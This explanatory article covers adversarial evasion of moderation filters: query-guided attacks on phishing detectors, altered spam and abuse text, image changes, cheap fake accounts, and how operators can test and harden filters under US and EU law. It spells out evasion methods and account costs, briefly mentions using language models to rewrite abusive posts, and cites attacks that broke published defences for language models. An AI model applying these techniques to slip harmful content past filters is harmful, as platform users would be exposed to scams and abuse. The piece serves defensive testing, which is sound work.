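Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Raze to the Ground*, measured how many queries an attacker needs when they can see a phishing detector's score. They attacked six detectors that earlier researchers had built. Three used only the page's code, and three also used its web address. The attack changed the code in ways that left the page looking and working the same. It tried these changes one after another and kept each one that lowered the score, with at most 36 queries per page.

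The researchers set each detector to flag 1% of legitimate pages by mistake, then tested it on 100 phishing pages. They compared their attack with a simpler one that makes the same change to every page and gets no feedback. The table gives the share of the phishing pages that each detector caught:

| Detector | Unaltered pages | Same change, no feedback | Changes guided by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
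| Neural network, code only | 81% | 33% | 0% |
| Neural network, code and address | 94% | 93% | 0% |
| Random forest, code only | 95% | 90% | 0% |
| Random forest, code and address | 97% | 96% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, code only | 72% | 51% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, code and address | 86% | 77% | 0% |

About 30 queries were enough to reduce detection to zero. After 11 queries, five of the six detectors caught fewer than half of the pages, and the sixth caught 53%. With only 100 pages, a result of zero is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%, but even at that rate the detectors would miss nearly all such pages.

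Feedback accounted for most of the difference in bypass rates. Without it, the bypass rate was about 1% for the best detector and 59% for the worst. Knowing exactly how one feature of the detector worked, including its threshold, didn't help much. The detectors still caught between 53% and 90% of the pages when an attacker had that knowledge but no feedback.

The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The detectors returned a score after each query, and Montaruli and colleagues had designed their changes from published descriptions of the features these detectors use. An attacker facing a production system would have to guess which features matter. The researchers left two things for later work: testing production detectors, and a version of the attack that uses only the detector's decisions, not its scores.

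The count of 30 queries therefore doesn't apply directly to a server-side system like Google's. The phisher has to wait for Google to find each version of a page, and the blocklist shows only a decision, not a score. The phisher could also lose a web address each time a test is detected. However, Montaruli and colleagues point out that anyone can query phishing detectors through VirusTotal, a service that checks submissions with many security companies' products. As with commercial image services, an attacker may be able to practise on a product away from the systems where its customers use it.

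### Cheap and expensive features

When the detectors also used the web address, they caught between 2 and 14 percentage points more of the unaltered pages. But the address made no difference in the end against the guided attack, even though the attacker never changed it. Harmless-looking code outweighed the evidence from the address, much as innocent words outweighed suspicious ones in the spam filters of 2004.

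Phishers write their pages' code and can change it for free. A new address costs a little money, and they usually have to steal a well-established one. Features that are hard for the attacker to change are therefore more useful to the defender, but only if the filter doesn't let many easily changed features cancel them out. In the campaign that Microsoft described, rewriting the code was easy, while removing the connection to a known phishing domain would have taken more effort.

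Features that are hard for attackers to fake aren't always reliable either. The same attackers sent their mail from a real business's account, so it benefited from that business's reputation as a legitimate sender. Some detectors recognise the logo on a page and check whether the address belongs to that brand. A phisher can't easily get the brand's real address, but can remove the logo so that the detector has no brand to check the address against.

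### What attackers changed in practice

Researchers can get past phishing detectors with optimised attacks, but phishers may not use them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated whether they do. A gradient is a calculation, normally based on the model's weights, that shows which small changes to an input would lower its score fastest. The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and found no evidence of an incident that involved such calculations.

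They then asked a security company for data from its deployed phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which it passed to human experts. (NIST's summary of the study gives 4,600, so the two numbers may count different subsets.) Most of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small part of the rest, the researchers found the cropped, masked and blurred images that NIST describes, and they note that such tricks have been known for decades.

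A phishing page can thus be hard for a detector to classify even if nobody designed it to evade detection. For example, it may imitate an unfamiliar brand or use a new layout. If most of the difficult pages are like this, an operator would gain more from keeping the training data up to date than from defending against optimised attacks.

However, a sample of uncertain cases leaves out the most successful attacks, and Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They did find that simple tricks were enough to make a modern commercial detector uncertain. The paper's website offers screenshots of the 100 evasive pages, which can also serve as test material.

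An attacker also doesn't need gradients to search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best one, and Montaruli and colleagues' attack on phishing detectors uses no gradients either. The absence of gradient calculations in practice is therefore weak evidence that nobody is probing a filter.

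Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners saved queries by spending more time, which a query count doesn't measure. A phisher who pays almost nothing for queries would probably prefer the quicker method.

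### Whether victims notice the changes

Phishing pages that get past a filter vary in how well they deceive people. Researchers showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a real detector. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others as phishing. The filter's misses can therefore range from harmless to serious, but a bypass rate counts them all equally.

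Apruzzese and colleagues found crude changes, such as a blurred logo, that a careful visitor might notice. Montaruli and colleagues changed the page's code without altering its appearance, so a visitor could notice only the usual signs of a fake page. If phishers moved from crude tricks to such code changes, users would be less likely to catch what the filter missed. An operator can respond by having people review a sample of the pages that got through, giving priority to the convincing ones.

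### Written posts

Social platforms also filter text, and their filters can use information about the account as well as the words. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook detects spam by examining activity through several layers in sequence, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Deep learning is most effective in the last layer, which only a few events reach. The outcome depends on several layers and doesn't appear immediately.

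This makes every query less informative for a spammer. If a post disappears an hour later, the spammer can't easily tell whether the wording, the link or the account's behaviour was responsible. Lowd and Meek's search for good words would work badly here, because it depended on knowing that one added word had changed the filter's decision. The system's design is a good argument for layers, but Apruzzese and colleagues give no figures for how much spam gets past it, so they don't show how much the layers help.

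The layers help less against a person who writes a single abusive post from an ordinary account, because there is no bulk activity to detect and the decision depends mostly on the text. Yang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that altered text could remain recognisable to people in over 86% of cases while moderation systems detected less than 1% of it. User reports may therefore be more useful than the classifier's score for such posts, even if the filter includes a text model trained to handle misspellings.

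Attackers can also have a language model rewrite a post. In EvoHarmBench, a test published in August 2026, success depended heavily on which model did the rewriting and whether it refused. Refusals can make a moderation filter look stronger than it is. Suppose a model refuses 80 out of 100 requests to rewrite an abusive post, and the filter accepts 10 of the 20 rewritten posts. The attack succeeds in only 10% of all requests, but the filter accepts 50% of the posts that reach it. An attacker who finds a more compliant model may get close to a 50% success rate.

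## Testing a filter before attackers do

An operator can test its own filter more thoroughly than any outsider, because it can switch off the penalties, see the scores and send as many queries as it likes. But the result depends on what the test counts. In the example of the rewritten posts, the same filter had a bypass rate of either 10% or 50%, according to whether refused requests counted as failed attacks. It is best to set the counting rules before testing starts.

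### Defining the harm and the budget

The operator first has to decide what an altered item must still do to cause harm. For example, an advertisement must keep a readable link or contact address, and a picture posted to humiliate someone must keep that person recognisable. Meeting these requirements usually matters much more than how small the change is.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities precisely enough that an experiment could disprove a claim of robustness. For example, an experiment could test the claim that someone with ten accounts, who sees only whether a post appears and can trigger at most 70 flags, gets fewer than 5% of blocked advertisements accepted. The claim "our filter resists manipulation" is too vague to test this way.

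The test should count total queries and flagged queries separately, because an attack that needs fewer queries overall may have more of them flagged. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector, the standard search used fewer total queries than one designed to limit flagged queries, but more than twice as many of its queries were flagged. With both counts, an operator can recalculate the resources an attack requires when penalties or posting limits change, without repeating the test.

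### Choosing lawful test material

Items the filter has already blocked are usually the most realistic test material. An operator can often keep a collection of spam, scams and adult pornography for testing, if privacy law and its own terms of service allow it.

Testing with child-abuse images is legally risky because possessing them is a crime, and a good purpose may be no defence. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Arkansas and some other US states exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws, but that stricter federal law still applies. Pfefferkorn, an expert quoted in the article, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour that would protect companies from prosecution for such tests. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks for a good-faith safe harbour in state law, which alone would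 not remove the federal risk. The debate is mainly about testing image generators, but someone who collects the same images to test an upload filter runs a similar risk.

An operator can test hash matching without any illegal material, because the fingerprint calculation works the same way whatever the picture shows. It can put fingerprints of its own harmless photographs on a separate test list, upload altered copies and count the matches.

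Operators can test a spam filter without sending real spam. Apache SpamAssassin's *The GTUBE* describes a fixed 68-character string that spam filters should recognise and flag. If a message containing the string arrives normally, the filter is probably off or misconfigured. If it is blocked, the operator knows that the filter is running, but not whether it would catch disguised spam.

Harmless images can't properly test a classifier meant to find new child-abuse images, because it has to recognise what the picture shows. Realistic synthetic images are also illegal in many places. The operator can ask the vendor for test results from an organisation that is legally allowed to hold such material, and test only the surrounding steps itself, such as whether a flagged upload reaches a reviewer.

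A tester could avoid collecting new explicit pictures by taking the ones that a classifier labels as explicit from a general collection, as Debenedetti and colleagues did. These pictures are good enough for comparing two attacks, but an operator needs real examples to estimate how much pornography gets through the filter.

*How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from the industry group Tech Coalition, recommends setting up protocols for responsible reporting. Testers then know in advance what to do if they come across illegal material.

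### Recording decisions on unaltered inputs

The next step is to submit every item unaltered and record the decision, the score, the time and the filter's version. The report should state how many items the filter accepted at this stage, because the bypass rate leaves out these ordinary misses, which can be the bigger problem. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested commercial text filters and found that Baidu's flagged only 280 of 1,000 unaltered spam messages.

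The operator should then resubmit the same items unchanged. Some filters give different answers to identical inputs, for example because they have a random component or because the sender's recent activity affects the score. Suppose a filter flags 912 pictures the first time and accepts nine of them the second time. About one percentage point of any bypass rate measured on those pictures could then be due to chance. An attacker can also exploit this variation by submitting the same file repeatedly.

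Repeating the unaltered submissions at the end of the test shows whether the filter changed during it. This matters most with a purchased service, which the vendor may update without notice.

### Metamorphic testing

A tester often can't say what the correct decision is for every item, because people disagree about what counts as abusive. Metamorphic testing avoids part of this problem by checking whether two decisions are consistent. If *f* is the filter and *T* is a change that leaves the meaning of an item *x* intact, the test requires:

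*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

If a filter blocks an insulting message, it should also block the same message with one word misspelled. If it accepts the misspelled version, the tester has found an error without needing an official label for either message. But a filter that blocked everything or accepted everything would pass every such test, so these tests are useful only alongside error rates on unaltered inputs.

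A sensible first test is to apply changes that ordinary users make all the time, such as cropping photographs, taking screenshots of posts, and forwarding pictures through apps that compress them again. If such a change alters the filter's decision, abusive material will get through even when nobody is trying to evade the filter.

The second group of changes should come from past abuse. Wang and colleagues had three people read 2,000 messages from collections of real user posts and spam. The readers labelled 1,476 as toxic, which in this study covers abuse, malicious advertising and pornography. They judged that the writers of 121 of these had deliberately altered the text to get past a filter. The researchers sorted the alterations into eleven kinds, which affected single characters, words or whole sentences. An operator can do the same with its own blocked posts and user reports, and will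 probably learn more about its attackers than from a published list.

*On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) also drew on evasive posts collected from social media. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) looked at harmful text inside pictures and derived 21 kinds of change from 5,000 real image messages. Pictures altered in these ways easily got past the five commercial products it tested.

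Wang and colleagues applied their changes to messages that three commercial text filters had originally flagged, then measured how many the filters accepted. These are the results when they combined a change to characters with a change to words:

| Product | Abuse | Spam | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 75.1% | not offered | 66.4% |
| Baidu | 30.5% | 50.2% | 45.1% |
| Huawei | 79.8% | 76.4% | 48.9% |

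An average for each product would have hidden that Baidu's filter was clearly weakest on spam and Huawei's was strongest on pornography. The researchers also seem to have tested Google's product on English messages and the other two on Chinese ones, so the table can't show whether Google's filter is better than Baidu's. A platform whose users write in several languages needs separate results for each language. The figures are from early 2023, and the products may have improved since.

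### Retraining and retesting

Wang and colleagues also showed how a filter's owner can use the failures to improve it. They trained their own abuse classifier, collected 300 altered messages that it had wrongly accepted, added them to the training data as examples of abuse and retrained it. The share of altered messages that the classifier accepted fell from 71.3% to 0.0% for one kind of change and from 81.4% to 3.5% for combined changes. After retraining, the highest rate for any kind was 5.9%. Accuracy on the original test messages fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%, or about 15 more errors among nearly 5,000 messages.

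This is a big improvement for 300 examples, but the researchers retested the classifier on the same kinds of change they had used to retrain it. Carlini and colleagues warn against this because a model can learn to resist one attack without becoming more robust in general. A tester could leave three of the eleven kinds out of the training data and use them only for the final test. The result would probably be worse, but closer to how the classifier would perform against a new kind of change.

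The classifier could also have learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of abuse, because all 300 added examples were both altered and abusive. It would then be more likely to flag harmless messages from people who write in dialect or type badly, and these errors would hardly change the reported accuracy.

To find out whether the changes used to test the filter also cause false positives, the operator has to apply them to innocent inputs and count how many the filter accepted before the change but flags afterwards. Suppose users send a million innocent pictures a day and crop 5% of them. If cropping causes the filter to flag an extra 0.2% of the cropped pictures, the filter blocks 100 more innocent pictures a day. The operator should repeat this count after each attempt to strengthen the filter.

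### Confirming that the harm survives

A filter that accepts a test case has made a mistake only if the content is still harmful, which a garbled message or a grey rectangle is not. *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (2023) lists as the main threat to its validity that some of its generated pictures and videos might no longer be harmful. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 44% of the test cases from leading automatic methods for language software were false alarms, with changed meaning or broken grammar.

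The researchers checked their method by asking two people to rate 1,100 altered sentences, 100 for each kind of change. On a scale from 1 to 5, the sentences averaged 4.51 for still being toxic and 4.12 for being something a real user might write. The raters saw the sentences one at a time in random order, so they couldn't compare an altered sentence with its original. This matters because a reader who has just seen the original will understand a disguised version much more easily than someone who hasn't.

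An operator with limited review time can concentrate on the altered items that the filter accepted, since only these can count as evasions. It should also have people check a sample of the blocked items to estimate how many the change made useless to an attacker. If half of all the items are useless, dividing the number of evasions by the total makes the filter look better than it is.

### A worked example

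In the study by Alecci and colleagues, for example, OpenAI's service flagged 912 of 1,000 unaltered pornographic pictures. After colour change B, it accepted 74 of those 912, a bypass rate of 8.1%.

Another random sample from the same collection would have given a slightly different number. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which for a rate *p* measured on *n* items is approximately:

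*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.081 and *n* = 912, the square root is about 0.009, and the interval runs from 6.3% to 9.9%. If researchers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for the whole collection.

If an operator with this filter receives 10,000 pictures altered in this way, all of which the filter would have blocked in their original form, it should expect to accept about 810 of them, with a plausible range of 630 to 990. If the 10,000 are simply explicit pictures, it should expect to accept about 1,620. About 880 of those would get through even without the change, since the filter missed 88 of the 1,000 unaltered pictures, and about 740 would get through because of it. This assumes that the change doesn't make the filter flag any picture it would otherwise have missed.

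The operator would need about 2,900 flagged pictures, more than three times as many, to narrow the interval to one percentage point either side. That is probably not worth the effort, because even 630 accepted pictures would be a reason to act, and the interval is not the main source of uncertainty.

The interval for the colour change covers only the chance involved in drawing pictures from one collection. Even a narrow interval can't account for untested changes or for pictures unlike those in the sample. On the same 912 pictures, one kind of noise had a bypass rate of 30%, far outside the interval. When the pictures came from UnsafeBench, the same colour change got 35% of the flagged ones past the same service.

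Results for small categories are much less certain. If an operator has only 50 flagged self-harm pictures and the filter accepts none of them after a change, the true bypass rate could still be as high as about 6%. A report that lists a 0% bypass rate should also give the number of pictures tested.

An attacker can also try several changes on the same picture. Alecci and colleagues' three colour changes got 12, 38 and 74 of the 912 pictures past OpenAI's service. An attacker who tried all three on every picture would get between 74 and 124 (13.6%) through, depending on how much the successes overlapped. Carlini and colleagues recommend finding the most effective attack for each item and then averaging over the items. That average can't be calculated from a table with one row per change, so the tester has to keep the filter's decision on each picture for each change.

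### Testing against someone who knows the defence

Suppose an operator adds a step that undoes colour change B before the picture reaches the classifier, and the bypass rate for that change falls to zero. This confirms that the step works as intended, but doesn't show what happens when attackers notice that B has stopped working and look for another trick.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks very limited in use, and argue that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The operator may keep some information secret, but only if it can easily replace that information after a leak and an attacker can't work it out from the filter's outputs. A random key could meet both conditions, but the general design of a filter doesn't. PhotoDNA, for example, leaked even though its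 owner kept the method secret.

Strong evidence shows that ordinary tests overestimate how well defences work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past most of 12 published defences for language models more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of the 12 had found attack success rates near zero. Those defences protect chatbots and similar systems rather than upload filters, so the percentages don't carry over, but ordinary tests overestimate upload filters in the same way.

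Random testing is also a slow way to find rare failures, which attackers search for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

The operator can give the design documents to someone who didn't build the filter and ask them to get past it. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked hard on a defence easily come to believe in it. The tester should be free to invent new attacks instead of only running existing tools, which were designed for older defences.

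How much time and computing power a test should allow the attacker is debatable. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers large resources because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. Most abuse filters would probably fail by that standard, and the operator would learn little about which improvement to make first. A filter can still be useful if evading it takes more effort than it is worth. The operator should therefore assume that the attacker fully knows the design but set realistic limits on time and computing power, then double those limits and see whether the result changes much. If it does, the claimed protection depends on the original limits being accurate.

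### Common errors and their signs

An operator may test its classifier directly and forget that the live service first resizes pictures, cleans up text or applies other rules. The same altered item may then get one decision from the classifier and another when a test account posts it. Testing the classifier alone can make the service look weaker than it is. For one kind of change, a research classifier accepted 86% of the altered abusive messages, while Baidu's and Huawei's full products accepted none, probably because they tidy the text before classifying it. Such a test can also make the service look stronger than it is, because a faulty rule may keep some uploads from reaching the classifier.

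A test can mistakenly count destroyed images as evasions. The sign is a bypass rate close to 100% at the strongest setting of some change, with no check by people. The near-perfect rates for unlimited noise in Alecci and colleagues' tests are an example. Extreme settings are still useful for checking the test. Any filter should fail once the picture contains only noise, so if the bypass rate stays low there, something may be wrong with the test. The report should show how the bypass rate grows with the strength of the change, and mark the point at which people no longer recognise the content.

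A public benchmark, which is a standard collection of test items, can overstate how well a filter works because a commercial model may have been trained on those items. A much better score on the benchmark than on similar material gathered after the model was trained is a sign of this. Operators can check for it with a small private collection that they renew regularly.

An attack can also fail because the tester applied it incorrectly. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that an attack guided by the filter's outputs does better than random noise of the same strength, and that allowing larger changes never makes an attack less successful. If either check fails, the low bypass rate is probably due to a bad attack.

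### Rules for outside testers

Outsiders may find weaknesses that staff have missed, but they need permission. An account holder who probes a filter usually breaks the terms of service and can lose the account. US law is also unclear. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers, which Tech Policy Press cites as a precedent for protecting tests of AI models. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, good-faith AI research still has no clear safe harbour. Some methods could create liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, or under the section of copyright law that bans breaking technical locks. Research on bias or trustworthiness may be less protected than research on security.

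A written agreement can remove much of this uncertainty between the operator and the tester. It should name the accounts and systems, the dates, the number of queries, and the material the tester may and may not submit. It can't authorise anything criminal law forbids, so it doesn't solve the problem of child-abuse images. Testers should also work in a separate environment or with posts only they can see, because a successful test on the public service shows real users pornography or a scam.

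An easy-to-use test environment gives testers more time to attack the filter. Carlini and colleagues mention an earlier review whose researchers spent five times as long rebuilding published defences as attacking them. At that ratio, an outside tester with two weeks would have little time left to find weaknesses.

Disclosure is more difficult because a collection of inputs that get past a live abuse filter is immediately useful to spammers. Carlini and colleagues, however, urge researchers to release their code and models so that others can find mistakes, and this has exposed many weak defences. A reasonable compromise is for the tester to report privately to the operator first and agree on a fixed publication date, so that the operator can't delay an embarrassing result indefinitely. The tester can later publish the measurement method and bypass rates without the working inputs, and give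 other researchers the full material on request.

Finally, somebody has to look at the material. Wang and colleagues warned their researchers and annotators about the content at every stage, told them they could leave at any time and provided counselling after the study. For a test that runs for months, counselling only at the end would be too late. The operator can also reduce exposure by sending people only the items that need a human decision. In the worked example, reviewers would see the 74 accepted pictures and a sample of the rest, instead of all 912.

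## Limiting what answers reveal and raising the cost of accounts

An outside attacker, unlike the operator's own testers, can't see the filter's scores or avoid its penalties unless its responses reveal too much or lost accounts are easy to replace. Most measures that limit what responses reveal or make accounts harder to replace also affect honest users, and some conflict with European law.

### Withholding scores

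Attackers who can't see a filter's scores learn something only when a version of their content crosses the threshold, rather than from every attempt, including blocked ones.

Most users lose nothing when a filter withholds its scores, because few would know what to do with them. Email administrators use scores to investigate misfiled messages, but they can look them up in a console that requires a login. Proofpoint said that its filter would work just as well without the scores that had leaked through its headers.

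Withholding scores makes an attacker's search longer but doesn't stop it. The attacker can still see whether a post appears, because the platform has to show accepted posts to their audience. If the boundary could lie at any of 256 positions between a blocked picture and an accepted one, eight yes-or-no answers are enough to find it, because each answer halves the range (2^8 = 256). The attacker has to repeat this in many directions to find an accepted version close to the original, so the full search takes hundreds of queries.

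Hiding scores doesn't help if the platform buys its classifier from a vendor that shows scores to any customer, because the attacker can test versions of a picture on the vendor's service and upload only the finished one.

Keeping the vendor's name secret is sensible but weak, because an attacker can try the few best-known services. Using an unusual threshold doesn't help much either, since an attacker who sees the scores can stay well below any plausible cut-off. The platform gets more protection by adding something the attacker can't rent, such as a second classifier of its own or information about the account.

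### Vaguer and slower answers

A service can tell users which rule a post broke without revealing which component of the filter caught it. An attacker who is told only "sexual content" learns almost nothing, because they chose the picture for its sexual content. A message that the picture was acceptable but the link was not would show the attacker what to replace. Withholding this detail also makes it harder for honest users to fix their posts, and someone whose holiday post was blocked over a link may waste time cropping the photograph.

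Reporting only rough grades, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", hides the exact score, but an attacker still sees progress when a picture drops from the top grade to the one below.

Delays slow down any search in which each query depends on the previous answer. The cost-aware search that Debenedetti and colleagues ran on a commercial detector took 311 queries for a typical picture. If every answer took an hour, the search would take 13 days. But an attacker could work on a hundred pictures at once and finish them all in the same 13 days. Delays therefore hinder someone who wants to humiliate a classmate tonight more than an advertiser who can wait.

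Delays also slow some attacks less than others. In a test on a standard image classifier, HopSkipJump spent about 92% of its queries on checks that an attacker could mostly send in groups, waiting once for each group. But to achieve equally small changes, it triggered 1,789 flags, compared with 244 for RayS, whose queries depend more on each other. Delays therefore push attackers towards methods that use up more accounts. Releasing decisions in batches, for instance on the hour, has a similar effect and also hides how long the filter spent on each item.

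How much a delay inconveniences honest users depends on the service. An hour's wait hardly matters for a photo archive but would ruin a live discussion. If an operator delays only the doubtful uploads, an attacker can tell that a picture which took ten minutes to appear was close to the threshold. Delaying every upload from new accounts avoids this.

The same problem arises when the filter holds doubtful posts for a person to review. "Held" is a third possible answer, and from it the attacker learns that the picture lies between clearly allowed and clearly blocked. Review is still much harder to get past than a delay, because a person can usually see that a picture is explicit even after it has been changed enough to fool the classifier. Review also makes some honest users wait. If a host holds 0.5% of 10 million daily uploads, reviewers have 50,000 posts a day to check.

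Finally, a platform can reduce a post's visibility without telling its author, which is often called shadow banning. The post looks normal to its author, so a careless attacker will think it got through, but a careful one will check from a second account. Shadow banning probably deceives honest users more reliably than it deceives skilled attackers, because honest users have no reason to check. They may go on posting for weeks to almost nobody, and they can't appeal against a decision they don't know about.

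### What replacement accounts cost

Most platforms send a code to a new user's phone number and ask the user to enter it. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks what these vendors charge in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. On average, a verification cost $0.08 for Meta and $0.10 for X or Instagram. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post.

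These prices put a figure on the attacks on the commercial detector. At seven violations per account, the cost-aware search needed 12 accounts and the standard one 25:

| Price assumed for each account | Price | 12 accounts | 25 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, world average | $0.08 | $0.96 | $2.00 |
| The same, if only 21% of verifications work | $0.38 | $4.57 | $9.52 |
| United States, average across platforms | $0.26 | $3.12 | $6.50 |
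| Japan, average across platforms | $4.93 | $59.16 | $123.25 |

The 21% is the researchers' success rate in verifying American Facebook accounts through one large vendor. With another vendor, more than 90% of attempts worked. The second row applies if the attacker also pays for failed attempts.

At the world average price, each flagged query costs the attacker about one cent. Even if the platform closed an account after a single violation, the 79 accounts needed for the cost-aware search would cost only $6.32. The time needed to set up and run the accounts is more likely to deter attackers than their price.

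The figures are a minimum in some respects, because an attacker may need an email address, an internet connection and some software as well as a verification. Accounts with a history cost extra. According to Indicator's *How much does a TikTok account cost*, sellers offer TikTok accounts that already have followers and are supposedly ready to earn money. The prices may have changed since July 2025. In April 2025, the UK passed Europe's first law against SIM farms. The researchers say their index can be used to track the law's effects once it is implemented.

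### Penalties, limits and verification

Because accounts are so cheap, stricter penalties hurt innocent people more than attackers. A photographer who posts 1,000 harmless swimwear pictures a year on a platform whose filter wrongly flags 0.5% of them would get an average of five strikes a year. If the errors are independent, lowering the limit from seven strikes to three would raise the photographer's chance of reaching it within a year from about 24% to 88%. The same change would raise the attacker's cost from $0.96 to $2.16.

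Penalties that accumulate are still useful, because without them an attacker wouldn't need a second account. An operator can make them fairer by removing a strike after a successful appeal and by having a person check the flags before it closes an established account. Keeping the number of permitted strikes secret would achieve little, because an attacker can learn it by getting one account closed.

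Limits on new accounts do less harm to existing users. If a new account can upload five pictures a day, an attacker with 12 accounts needs six days to make the 311 queries of the cost-aware search. With 63 accounts, which cost about $5, the attacker can finish in one day. Someone who joined to share a wedding album needs weeks to upload it. The platform can lift the limit gradually as the account gets older, but it should be careful about using popularity as evidence of good faith, because a 2022 study found that about ten euros would buy 200 fake comments.

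Phone verification can be made more expensive to fake. Cheap vendors often use virtual numbers, which many platforms now recognise and block. Numbers from physical SIM cards are much harder to tell from a normal customer's, but cost vendors more. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID.

An operator elsewhere can't simply adopt the Japanese price, because an attacker will use a number from the cheapest country the platform accepts. Accepting only local numbers would shut out some migrants and travellers. Small image hosts have a further problem, because one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost by selling codes for the popular ones, so a code for a little-known host can be almost pure profit.

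Checking identity documents or payment cards is stronger, but it excludes people who have neither and deters those with good reasons to stay anonymous. An operator can reduce this harm by asking for such proof only after an account's first flag or two. Most honest users would then never be asked, while an attacker would be asked on nearly every account.

### When accounts are linked

If a platform can tell that one person controls several accounts, it can count their strikes together. Twelve accounts that the attacker runs from one phone would then share a limit of seven violations instead of 84, and the cost-aware search would end after seven of its 79 flagged queries.

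To continue, the attacker has to make the accounts look unrelated, which may require a separate device, connection and payment method for each. The cost becomes:

cost = *n* × *a* + *k* × *s*

Here *n* is the number of accounts, *a* is the price of an account, *k* is the number of separate set-ups and *s* is the price of a set-up. Without linking, one set-up is enough. With perfect linking, every account needs its own. If a set-up costs $5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the sums look like this:

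| | No linking | Perfect linking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-aware search, 12 accounts | $5.96 | $60.96 |
| Standard search, 25 accounts | $7.00 | $127.00 |

Linking raises the cost of the cost-aware search about tenfold. Closing each account after one violation would raise it only to $11.32, for one set-up and 79 accounts. If the platform also recognised half of the new set-ups before they became useful, the attacker would need about twice as many.

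How quickly a platform links accounts also matters, because closing them doesn't erase what the attacker has already learned about the filter's boundary, and someone who buys accounts one at a time has few to lose. A platform that immediately shares strikes between linked accounts can stop the search early, but if it finds the link a month later, it mostly removes accounts that the attacker has finished with.

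IP addresses are a poor basis for linking accounts, because the vendors route traffic through mobile networks to hide its origin and many honest customers may share an address. Devices and payment methods are better evidence, but families and schools share computers and tablets, and people sell their old phones. Similar behaviour, such as following the same schedule or posting the same advertisement, can connect accounts that have no equipment in common, but honest users with a shared interest, such as members of a fan club, also behave alike.

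An operator that wrongly links two accounts punishes one person for another's violations. It is therefore better to use a single weak match to limit uploads or trigger a review, and the operator can reserve account closures for cases where several kinds of evidence agree.

### What EU law requires

Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a hosting service must explain its restrictions to the users affected (Article 17). An online platform, which is a hosting service that spreads users' material to the public, must also handle complaints and can't leave the decisions entirely to software (Article 20). Providers must publish reports on their moderation, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools (Article 15). Most micro and small companies are exempt from Articles 15 and 20, but not from Article 17.

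Article 17 covers more than deleted posts. In *Fair Moderation Process*, Husovec (2024) counts suspended content and shadow banning as restrictions of visibility, and reduced speed as a restriction of the service. A platform that holds one user's post or slows one user's account may therefore owe the user an explanation. A uniform delay or upload limit for all new accounts probably requires only a general disclosure. Husovec argues that this is enough when a change doesn't target specific items, but he expects disputes about which changes qualify.

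The explanation must state the kind of restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual rule and the ways to challenge it. Where relevant, it must also state how long the restriction lasts, where it applies and whether the service used automation. It must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and give the user enough information to contest the decision. The service can generate the text automatically. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the duty applies from the date of the restriction at the latest, so a platform can't shadow-ban a user and explain it later.

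There is an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". A network of fake accounts that advertises a sex app with thousands of disguised pictures would probably qualify, so the platform could reduce its reach without telling its operators. One person who posts an explicit picture of a former partner wouldn't qualify, because the post is neither commercial nor high-volume. Husovec considers the exception narrow and notes that it usually wouldn't cover even mass-produced war propaganda. If the filter mistakes a small shop for a spammer, the shop gets no explanation and may not know that its reach was reduced.

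Article 17 also doesn't apply if the service has no electronic contact details for the user, as may be the case for image hosts that accept uploads without registration. When an authority orders a removal under the Act's own procedure, separate rules on informing the user apply instead. It is less clear whether Article 17 covers email. Husovec places some messaging apps among the services that don't have to justify individual decisions, so a mail provider should check how the law classifies its service.

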